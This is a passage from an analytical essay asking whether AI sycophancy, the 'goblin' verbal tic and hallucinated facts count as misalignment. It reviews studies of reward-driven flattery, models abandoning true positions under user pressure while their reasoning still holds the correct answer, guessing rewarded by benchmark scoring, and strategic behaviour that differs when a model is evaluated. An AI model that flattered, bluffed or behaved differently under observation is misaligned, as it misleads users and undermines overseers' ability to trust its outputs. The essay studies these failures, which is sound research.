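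They then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset in which crowdworkers had marked the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how each feature affected people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φᵢ is +1 if reply A has more of feature *i*, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ measures how strongly people prefer that feature. The logistic function σ turns the total into a probability, and a total of 0 gives 50%. If two replies differ in only one feature and its weight is 0.24, people choose the reply with more of it 56% of the time.

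No single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. The ratings therefore favoured agreement only slightly, but reinforcement learning might still turn that small, consistent preference into a strong habit.

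Developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict people's choices, and use its scores as the reward instead of having people score every output during training. Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that also explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, since each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections were not selected this way.

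The reward cannot be the whole explanation for sycophancy, because Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Some forms of sycophancy increased during that training. But in a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues measured three forms and found that selecting replies by the preference model's score reduced two of them.

At Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tested the explanation again in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They separated cases where the user was right from those where the user was wrong, since people have good reason to prefer agreement with a true claim. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

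| Dataset | Who compared the replies | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The first dataset is the one Sharma and colleagues used. In it, people preferred agreement much more for true factual claims than for mistaken moral ones, which weakens the simple explanation that raters reward flattery as such. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement was strongest for mistaken moral claims. Its voters were real users picking the reply they liked, so their votes resemble a thumbs-up more than paid annotation does. The result therefore fits OpenAI's suspicion about its own users' ratings. But the last two columns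 differ in subject matter as well as in truth, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on these ratings.

Rewarding a model only for deserved agreement may still teach it to flatter. If most of the claims in the training data are true, the model may learn that agreement is rewarded and agree with false claims too. Zhao and colleagues trained models to praise users, using only examples in which the user's solution was correct. When given the same prompt as in training, the models also confirmed incorrect solutions.

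Flattery can also arise without human raters. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write grading rules for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request did not mention agreement, but the rules for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model on the rules for each of 20 qualities, and on opposite rules for comparison. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rules and 36.9% with the opposite rules. They had chosen the 20 qualities because they seemed likely to produce sycophancy, and randomly chosen qualities had mixed effects. The experiment shows that flattery can arise this way, but not that it often does. It closely resembles the goblin case because in both, a grader meant to reward an attractive quality also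 rewarded something that tended to come with it.

### Sycophancy in current models

Developers have known about sycophancy for years but have not solved it. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user press eight recent models over five messages for the answer it wanted. The models gave way or flattered the user in 26.2% to 64.4% of scenarios, with Grok 4.6 lowest and Gemini 3.8 Flash highest. GPT-6 Astra did so in 27.4%. These rates do not measure how often ordinary users meet sycophancy, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and favoured the one that a test model had failed.

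In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user defend a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, with a new argument each turn for as many as 25 turns. Within five turns, four commercial models asserted the falsehood as their own view in 25% to 51% of conversations, depending on the model. By turn 25 the range was 65% (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 97% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). These figures include some ignorance, because the first reply did not give the correct answer in 2% to 8% of all conversations, depending on the model. The models gave way less often when the user was defending a stereotype, in 20% to 62% of conversations. Tang, Wei and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train models specifically not to endorse stereotypes but have no equivalent training for defending facts.

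Results depend a lot on the test. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) reports reversal rates for 17 models, ranging from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral-7B. More capable models were less sycophantic, which suggests that sycophancy is not simply getting worse as models improve. Comparisons over time support this. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports mean sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48 for three successive generations of Gemini. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same opening messages to 54 models and found no clear trend.

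When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to prioritise accuracy, Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4% to 3.1%. But the models' responses also became colder. In scenarios that tested whether a model acknowledged the user's feelings, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt asking for both accuracy and warmth avoided this problem, but it reduced Gemini's sycophancy only to 24.9%. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere.

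### What separates flattery from a tic

Unneeded mentions of goblins are annoying at worst, while a chatbot that urges an angry person to act on impulse may do real damage. This difference in harm doesn't determine whether either habit is misalignment, because a capability error, such as giving the wrong drug dose, can be just as harmful.

With both goblins and flattery, a reward gave higher scores to outputs with an unintended trait, and training made the trait more common. Zhao and colleagues found that the two habits also spread in similar ways. They trained a model so that its replies under a playful prompt resembled its ordinary replies, then trained either goblins or sycophancy into it under that prompt. Both habits spread further than they would have without the first round of training. The gap between the behaviour's rate under the training prompt and its average rate elsewhere shrank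 from 61.9 points to 51.3 for goblins and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy.

The two habits differ in how they relate to the reward. Goblins happened to accompany playful writing, so OpenAI could penalise creature words and still reward playfulness. Flattery, however, is a direct way to gain the approval that a thumbs-up measures. If developers penalise compliments, they still reward replies that leave out bad news. Flattery is therefore likely to return in new forms as long as approval is part of the reward.

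Flattery also varies with the user, and nobody has reported the same of the goblins. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Without any profile, the models wrongly agreed with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but only 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. We'd expect this of a system that pursues approval, since contradicting the first kind of user is more likely to displease them.

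But a system that merely imitates people might do the same. People tend to give way to those who dislike being contradicted, and a model trained on human conversations could reproduce this without having any goal. Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which fits this explanation, although its earlier fine-tuning could also be responsible.

The two habits seem more different than they are because of the words used to describe them. Sharma and colleagues define sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes models that "single-mindedly" pursue approval. Both definitions imply a motive before anyone has looked for one. We could also describe the goblins as attempts to win the Nerdy grader's approval, but nobody does, perhaps because flattering a scoring program seems less natural than flattering a person.

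### Telling sycophancy from helpfulness

A definition without a motive avoids this problem. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose three conditions, all of which a reply must meet to be sycophantic:

- The user has given a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves.
- The reply shifts towards that cue.
- The shift damages what they call epistemic integrity, for example by leaving out a needed correction or by overstating how certain something is.

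Suppose a user writes, "I've put my savings into my brother's restaurant and I'm so excited." A reply that shares the excitement and asks about the lease is ordinary warmth, because it meets the first two conditions but not the third. If the model has no information about the restaurant but calls the investment a brilliant decision, its reply meets all three. If the user then shares three years of healthy accounts and the model becomes more positive, the third condition is again not met, because the model is responding to evidence. The goblin habit doesn't meet the first condition, because goblins appear whether or not the user has expressed a view.

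The third condition requires judgement, so people will sometimes disagree about how much correction a reply should include. Li and colleagues have tried their rules on only 48 examples so far. But their approach lets researchers agree that a reply is sycophantic even if they disagree about why the model produced it.

### Habit, wrong objective or strategy

A model might wrongly agree that 91 is prime for at least three reasons. It may have a habit of agreeing after pushback, with no aim behind it. It may have learned the wrong objective, so that it sincerely treats the user's satisfaction as the point of the conversation. Or it may agree strategically, to get a good rating that serves some other goal. The reply could be identical in all three cases.

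Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, states the difference between the last two mathematically. Let *H* be the goal that people intend, *A* the system's actual goal, *B* its behaviour, and *O* whether someone is evaluating it (1 if so, 0 if not). The mutual information *I(X; Y)* measures how much knowing *X* tells us about *Y*. If the system has the wrong objective, *I(H; A)* is low, because its goal reflects little of what people intended. Its behaviour still matches its own goal, whether or not anyone is watching. If the system is being strategic, its behaviour reveals much less about its goal under evaluation:

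I(A; B | O = 1) ≪ I(A; B | O = 0)

Tests of sycophancy normally record only how a model behaves during evaluation, when both kinds of system can behave identically. Young concludes that to tell them apart, researchers would have to vary whether the model believes it is being evaluated, or examine its internal states.

Both are difficult. The formulas include *A*, which nobody can yet measure, and they assume that the system has a goal, so they don't apply to a mere habit. A convincing case of *O* = 0 is hard to create for a chatbot because users can rate almost any conversation.

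Behaviour in chosen situations can still provide some evidence. Suppose a user says they enjoy being contradicted, and then says something true. A model with a habit of agreeing will agree, while one that pursues approval has a reason to object. If it objects, though, it may just be treating the user's remark as an instruction. Telling a model that nobody will rate the conversation could also help show whether it pursues approval, provided the model believes it. Some researchers have begun to test more directly whether models seek their grader's approval.

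Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, and reading it helps too. Tang, Wei and colleagues examined the reasoning of four models when they gave in. It still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. Tang, Wei and colleagues take such cases to suggest that the model chooses to please the user. The cases are strong evidence against ignorance but weaker evidence of a choice, since a false reply can also come from habit, as when people say "I'm fine, thanks" while knowing that they are not.

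### "Training artifact" names a cause

Training can produce habits, wrong objectives and strategies. Calling ChatGPT's flattery a training artifact therefore does not establish which of these it is, or whether it is misalignment.

People often use the label "artifact" as if it ruled out misalignment. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, called the GPT-4o incident "an AI personality bug" and compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage. That description fits how OpenAI handled the problem, since engineers found a likely cause in a recent change and reversed it. But if a cause in training were enough to rule out misalignment, almost nothing could be misaligned. Suppose a future system schemed against its developers because a badly designed reward had taught it to. The scheming would be both an artifact of that reward and a clear case of misalignment. An artifact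 can also be a capability error, as in the case of the botanist missing from the training text.

The label is still useful because it helps developers know where to look. After finding the cause of the goblin habit, OpenAI knew which reward to remove and which words to filter out. Finding a cause can also make one of the other labels more plausible. The reward for Nerdy replies explains the goblin habit without the model having any aim. But if training produces aims at all, we would expect a reward for user approval to produce an aim of getting approval.

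### Whose wishes count?

Nearly every definition of misalignment refers to what somebody wants, so whether the GPT-4o update made the model less aligned depends on whose wants count. Users in the A/B test liked the update. OpenAI's published principles for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage sycophancy, but OpenAI had also added a reward for pleasing users. If "what people want" means what users want when they rate a response, the update may have made the model more aligned.

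There is evidence that people like being flattered. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single sycophantic conversation made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that participants still consistently preferred the sycophantic models. In a 2025 preprint of the study, sycophancy raised people's rating of the reply by 0.38 points and their stated likelihood of returning by 0.51, but lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 0.53.

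Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, found that an ordinary chatbot, though clearly sycophantic, moved people away from their first inclination on average, apparently because it also gave them useful information. They had 1,500 people make choices about matters such as investments and charitable giving, some after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's first inclination. A version told to be more sycophantic did not make people's choices more extreme than having no chatbot, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

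The two studies are compatible. People may enjoy some validation but dislike a lot of it, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models already provide about as much as users want. How much people want probably also depends on the subject. Someone deciding how to invest wants to get it right, while someone in a quarrel may mainly want to hear that the other person is to blame.

This makes a single rating poor evidence of what a user wants. Someone may give a reply a thumbs-up and, a week later, wish the chatbot had talked them out of sending an angry message. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But even lasting satisfaction doesn't show that the reply was good, because the other person in the quarrel also has interests and never gets to rate the conversation. The motivational definition leaves out those interests unless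 the operator cares about them. Under that definition, a model that did exactly what a self-righteous user wanted on full reflection would be aligned with that user, and any objection to its behaviour would need other grounds.

OpenAI's training rewarded behaviour that departed from its stated principles, and the model moved towards that behaviour. One could therefore say that the company was misaligned, not the model. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI, but it does not rule out misalignment in the model, since such a gap is the misspecification that Kenton and colleagues treat as a source of misaligned behaviour.

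### Verdicts on the two habits

Both habits count as misalignment under the behavioural definition whenever people do not want them. That verdict is less stable for the goblins, because OpenAI admits that some people found them delightful. Flattery is misalignment if we judge by the Model Spec or by what users want on reflection, but much of it is not if we judge by users' ratings.

The goblins are most likely not misalignment under the motivational definition. A human assistant who is doing their best may have an irritating turn of phrase, and nobody would infer from it that they have some other aim. A model with no aims at all is misaligned on the reading that requires it to be trying to help, but it would be misaligned without the goblins too. Whether flattery is misalignment depends on which of the three explanations is right. If the model sincerely pursues approval, or flatters strategically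 to serve a goal of its own, it is misaligned on either reading. Habitual flattery is a more serious fault than the goblins, but like them it is compatible with an honest attempt to help.

The interpretive definition separates the two habits most clearly. Saying that ChatGPT "wants to mention goblins" predicts little except that it will keep mentioning them, but saying that a model "wants the user to approve" predicts that it will agree more with people who dislike contradiction, and more when it has a description of the user. It also predicts that appeals to emotion will work well. In experiments by Tang, Wei and colleagues, such appeals weakened the model's position 44.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for all tactics together. Dung, who already suspected that ChatGPT's goal was partly to please its raters, could count flattery as misalignment on this evidence. Frankish could answer that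 people ordinarily give way to someone who is upset, even if doing so is sometimes a mistake.

The capability test gives the most surprising result, because it classes the goblins as misalignment more easily than the flattery. The model can write without goblins, and it could surely learn from a few examples that someone asking about a tax return does not want them. That meets both of the test's conditions, so a harmless verbal tic counts as misalignment. Models can also resist pressure far better than they normally do, as shown by the large effect of telling them to prioritise accuracy. But flattery counts as misalignment under this test only if the user would, at least on reflection, prefer the franker reply.

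## Invented facts when the model does not know the answer

A model that invents a botanist's birthday doesn't know the real date, whereas a model that wrongly agrees that 91 is prime has often just given the right answer. Ignorance explains why the first model can't give the true date, but not why it gives a false one instead of saying "I don't know".

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain the two separately. Their main example is also a birthday. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 when Adam Kalai was born, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

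### Why predicting text produces false birthdays

Kalai and colleagues show that a base model would make errors even if every sentence it learned from were true. Their proof compares writing statements with a task that seems easier, judging whether a given statement is valid. Where valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart, a model that writes statements will also make errors.

They start from a set of plausible statements, some valid and some not. The base model gives each statement a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the errors. They then imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid ones from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The model serves as the judge. A statement passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the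 share of the test that this judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, which is usually tiny compared with |E|. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements that pass and their share of real text.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and both imply that the model makes errors when it writes. If the judge accepts an error, the model must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the judge rejects valid statements, then real text contains statements to which the model gives low probability. A calibrated model gives its low-probability statements the same total probability as they have in real text. Valid statements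 can account for very little of that total, because there are few of them and each has a low probability, so the rest goes to errors.

Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text. Of the 365 statements of the form "she was born on this date", one is valid and 364 are false. A model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. Valid statements make up half of the test, and the judge gets only those wrong, so err_iiv is 1/2. No statement passes, so δ is 0. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost the same as the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

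A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and the δ term in the formula accounts for this. If real text gives the date whenever the question comes up, such a model has a δ of 1, and the minimum error rate falls below zero. But pre-training tends to push δ towards zero, and so away from such a model, because if the model's probabilities above the cut-off were too high or too low overall, rescaling them would improve its predictions.

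### Birthdays that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often to expect these errors for arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody could work out from a pattern. They use an idea of Alan Turing's for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the text never gives. A calibrated base model should therefore get at least about 20% of all the further questions wrong.

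The facts that appear only once in the training data indicate how many others are missing from it. This does not mean that models forget facts they have seen once.

The exact result includes corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training statements and sr is the share of them whose fact appears once. With 100 million birthday statements, an sr of 20% and a δ of 0, the corrections come to about 2 percentage points, so the minimum is 18%. With only a million statements, it drops to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method does nearly as well as the minimum allows, with an error rate of about 20% in the larger case.

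These percentages are unlikely to hold for a real chatbot, because users' questions don't come in the same proportions as statements in the training text. But the result does explain why models rarely get a country's capital wrong but often invent details about obscure people.

Hallucination has causes other than missing facts. When asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word in the question contains only one. Models process text as tokens, not letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its reasoning first, counts correctly. Models have also often invented references to books and articles, even though authors and libraries list these in many places, so few should appear only once in the training data.

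### Why guessing survives later training

The minimum error rate applies to base models. Post-training can remove this calibration, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid hallucination entirely by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for general readers, also says that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain.

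Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining guesses to the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that developers use to compare models. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. If a model is 30% sure of a date, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is the better choice, and it would be even if the model were only 1% sure.

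They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that a model should have before it answers. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). The same guess is now worth

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

and the model should abstain. In general, a guess with probability p of being right is worth (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t.

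"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real users out of ten, and its grading instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair reply containing factual errors.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, shows how this affects rankings by comparing two models. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, because it declined to answer most of the questions. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini higher.

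This is good evidence that benchmarks favour guessing, but only indirect evidence that training does. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes the two and argues that changing how benchmarks are scored would change the training reward only where a benchmark is also used as training data. This happens when developers use the school mathematics problems in the benchmark GSM8K for reinforcement learning. A response without the right number then gets no reward, however honest it is. Otherwise, benchmarks influence models less directly, by affecting which methods developers keep and which version they release.

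### How often models guess

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to four models without mentioning any penalty. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The percentages below are calculated from their published scores and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
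|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also removed some right ones, so a developer who cared only about the number of right answers would leave it out.

Telling models to abstain when unsure does not solve the problem. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) asked models 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law and medicine and told them that no answer was better than a wrong one. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it did not get right. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate models tested, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right but had a hallucination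 rate of 26%.

For models from 2026, the website Live in the Future lists rates on this benchmark of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand, and newer models have since come out, but they suggest that models still guessed despite their greater general ability.

### Not knowing the fact and not saying so

A model that invents a person's birthday fails both to know the date and to admit that it doesn't know. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests models' knowledge of people, places and other things, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B differed almost entirely in how often they admitted not knowing. Each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on less than 3%. As a result, Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%.

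A model can abstain too often. On the same benchmark, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half of the questions, which would make a chatbot tiresome to use.

A model can admit ignorance reliably only if something inside it registers the ignorance. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such a signal in ten open models, using questions that have no known answer or whose answer is missing from the supplied text. Just before the model wrote its first word, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an admission such as "I don't know". Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the difference between these tendencies correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time on average, where chance would be 50%. Yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable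 questions. Some components in the models' earlier layers pushed towards answering, and components in later layers counteracted them too weakly.

Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control, not of knowledge. That may be too strong for some of the 27%, because a signal that is informative on average can be absent in a particular case, leaving the model nothing to act on. But the researchers also trained a small program to read the relevant components, and it was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models at deciding when to abstain, so the models were not using all the information they had.

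Training can reduce invented answers. *KARL* (2026) describes a reward that depends on whether the model knows the answer to the question. Training on 19,200 questions cut the hallucination rate by 38.6% for a small Llama model and 20.3% for a small Qwen model, and accuracy rose slightly. The method had to avoid an "abstention trap", in which a model learns early in training to refuse nearly everything. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

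### Brennan's argument that bluffing is misalignment

The blogger Ozy Brennan argues in *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* that many apparently stupid errors come from misalignment rather than a lack of ability. A military drone that shoots a child may be unable to aim, or it may aim well but have learned to shoot people in hats, because the soldiers in its training data wore hats and the civilians did not. Brennan calls the first drone incapable and the second misaligned, and counts hallucination as misalignment. Models can say "I don't know" and can often tell when they are uncertain, but training rewarded them for correct guesses and not for admitting that they didn't know.

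The first premise is plainly true. The second is true to a degree, as Nguyen and colleagues' results show. But Kalai and colleagues also told their four models the penalty for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Either they overestimated their chances of being right or they failed to act on a correct estimate. An overestimate would be a lack of ability, which Brennan's argument does not cover.

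Brennan also mentions that activity associated with lying appears inside models when they hallucinate. That would be stronger evidence of deception in cases where the model has the true answer. In the botanist's case the model lacked the answer, so it could be hiding only its own uncertainty.

One reply is that the developer chose the incentive, so the complaint should be against the company, as with the GPT-4o update. This reply has some merit, especially now that OpenAI researchers have published a description of the incentive. A developer that understands the effect and keeps the reward has accepted some bluffing in exchange for more right answers. But accepting a side effect is different from wanting it, and a false bluff is still the outcome OpenAI says it wants least, since its Model Spec ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. The user, who wanted either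 the date or a warning, also never agreed to the exchange.

In another reply, a reader of Brennan's essay asked why ordinary buggy software would not be an alignment problem too. The reader thought the concept had been worth studying because it described a new kind of risk, in which a machine acts as if it were hostile. Brennan can exclude some ordinary bugs, such as a wrong rate typed into a tax program, because the program has not learned a wrong goal from rewards and has no hidden ability to notice the mistake.

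Trained software is harder to exclude from the category of misaligned systems. One example is a spam filter that estimates the probability that each email is junk. Its developers trained it as if losing a real email were no worse than letting a junk one through, so it deletes anything it rates above 50%. Its users would much rather see a doubtful email than lose it. The filter could use its estimates to identify doubtful emails and leave them alone, but it was trained to weigh the two errors wrongly. This is very close to Brennan's account of hallucination. Anyone who accepts that account should probably call the filter misaligned too, and the term then covers many ordinary faults.

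Brennan's distinction is still useful because it helps predict which remedies will work. If hallucination were only ignorance, models that know more would invent less when they do not know the answer. GPT-5 and Grok 4 knew the most of the models that Jackson and colleagues tested, yet they still guessed at most of what they did not know. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) goes further, describing a "reward hacking dynamic" in which models learn to sound confident because confidence tends to go with reward. Under exam scoring, though, a guess is the best answer available under the rules, not a way of exploiting a loophole.

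### Do hallucination and sycophancy share one structure?

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) claims that hallucination and sycophancy are mathematically the same problem. It describes such failures as rational behaviour by an agent with mistaken beliefs about what earns reward, rather than as temporary artifacts of training.

In their model, the agent chooses between a truthful reply and a fluent falsehood. A grader approves the truth with probability p_T and the falsehood with probability p_F. The agent does not know these numbers, and it wrongly assumes that they add up to 1. It therefore has only one belief to learn, θ, the chance that a falsehood earns approval, and it takes the chance for truth to be 1 − θ. If it tells falsehoods a share π of the time, the belief that best fits its experience is

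θ = π × p_F + (1 − π) × (1 − p_T)

and it prefers falsehoods whenever θ is above 0.5.

Suppose the grader approves 80% of truths and 60% of falsehoods. An agent that understood this would tell the truth. But an agent that always tells falsehoods sees 60% of them approved, concludes that only 40% of truths would be, and keeps telling falsehoods. An agent that always tells the truth sees 80% approval and keeps telling the truth. Which habit an agent settles into depends on whether it starts out telling more or less than 75% falsehoods. Honesty is the only stable outcome if the grader approves more than half of truths and less than half of falsehoods. The same formulas model sycophancy if "fluent falsehood" is replaced with "agreeing with the user's mistake".

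The parallel is exact because Xu and colleagues make the same assumptions in both cases. Whether real hallucination and sycophancy share a structure depends on those assumptions being true, and three of them are doubtful.

Some explanations of invented facts assume an agent that holds beliefs about reward and tries to maximise it. For a system that may have no goals, this assumes much of what is in dispute, since reinforcement learning can work without the model having any beliefs about reward.

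They also assume that a truthful reply is always available. This is usually true of sycophancy, where the model often has the right answer and could recognise the sycophantic one as false. But a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know can't choose to give the true date. It can only guess or abstain. If we treat abstaining as the truthful reply and apply exam scoring to a model that is 30% sure, p_T is 0 and p_F is 0.3. The theory then predicts that the agent will alternate, because after a run of guesses it believes that abstaining scores better, and after a run of abstentions it believes that guessing does. Kalai and colleagues' account predicts steady guessing, which is closer to how GPT-5 and Grok 4 behaved on SimpleQA.

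The trap comes from assuming that the two chances add up to 1. An agent that learned them separately and tried both replies often enough would settle on whichever reply earned more. Xu and colleagues offer no direct evidence that language models cannot treat the two chances separately.

Their experiment tests sycophancy, not hallucination. They told models from six families to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score", let them choose 50 times between agreeing with a user's mistake and correcting it, and showed them the results of their last ten choices. The models behaved much as the theory predicts, reliably favouring correction only when the grader usually approved it and usually rejected agreement. But the instructions gave the models the goal of maximising reward, and the experiment involved no training.

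In both failures, as in the goblin habit, a score can favour something that merely tends to accompany a good answer. This pattern is too general to determine whether a failure is misalignment.

### Whether each definition counts the invented birthday

The behavioural definition counts the invented birthday as misalignment, since neither the user nor the developer wants it. But the definition does not easily separate this failure from an honest "I don't know", which also falls short of what the user wanted, though less badly.

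Under the motivational definition, not knowing the date is never misalignment. Bluffing is compatible with good motives if the model was trying to help and overestimated its chance of being right, like the assistant who mistakenly buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. It is misalignment if the model was trying to score well at the user's expense. One result slightly favours the first explanation. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess if unsure, the share of questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, so at least some of its guessing depends on what the user asks for. But a model with no aims would do the same if it had learned to follow instructions, and its bluffs would count as misalignment only if alignment requires a model to be trying to help.

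On the interpretive definition, the answer depends on whether "it wants to pass the exam" predicts the model's answers better than "it wants to inform the user". The exam reading explains why models guess when nobody mentions a penalty. Neither explains why they answer too often when the penalty is explicit, since that loses marks and misinforms the user. This overconfidence looks more like bad play in Frankish's chat game than like the pursuit of a wrong goal that Dung describes.

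The result of the capability test depends on which answer we compare with the bluff. The model couldn't have given the true date, so that comparison does not show misalignment. It could easily have said "I don't know", but we also need to ask whether it could tell that it should. Light training such as KARL's suggests that models often can. A bluff is therefore misalignment if the model could have detected its own ignorance, but as far as anyone has shown, it is a capability error if the model had no way of doubting the false date.

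## False answers when the model has the right one

Missing knowledge explains why a model can't give an obscure botanist's birthday, but models also give wrong answers to questions they answer correctly at other times. People do this too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls this kind of error in language models a "semantic illusion", meaning a wrong answer from a model that can correctly answer the same question, or an equivalent one, without further training.

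These errors look more like misalignment than a guess about the botanist does, because the model had the right answer. But it may have failed to retrieve that answer rather than withheld it.

### Telling ignorance from error

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three small open models trivia questions, posing each question six times. They counted an answer as known to the model if it appeared all six times and as unknown if it never appeared. They left out the cases in between.

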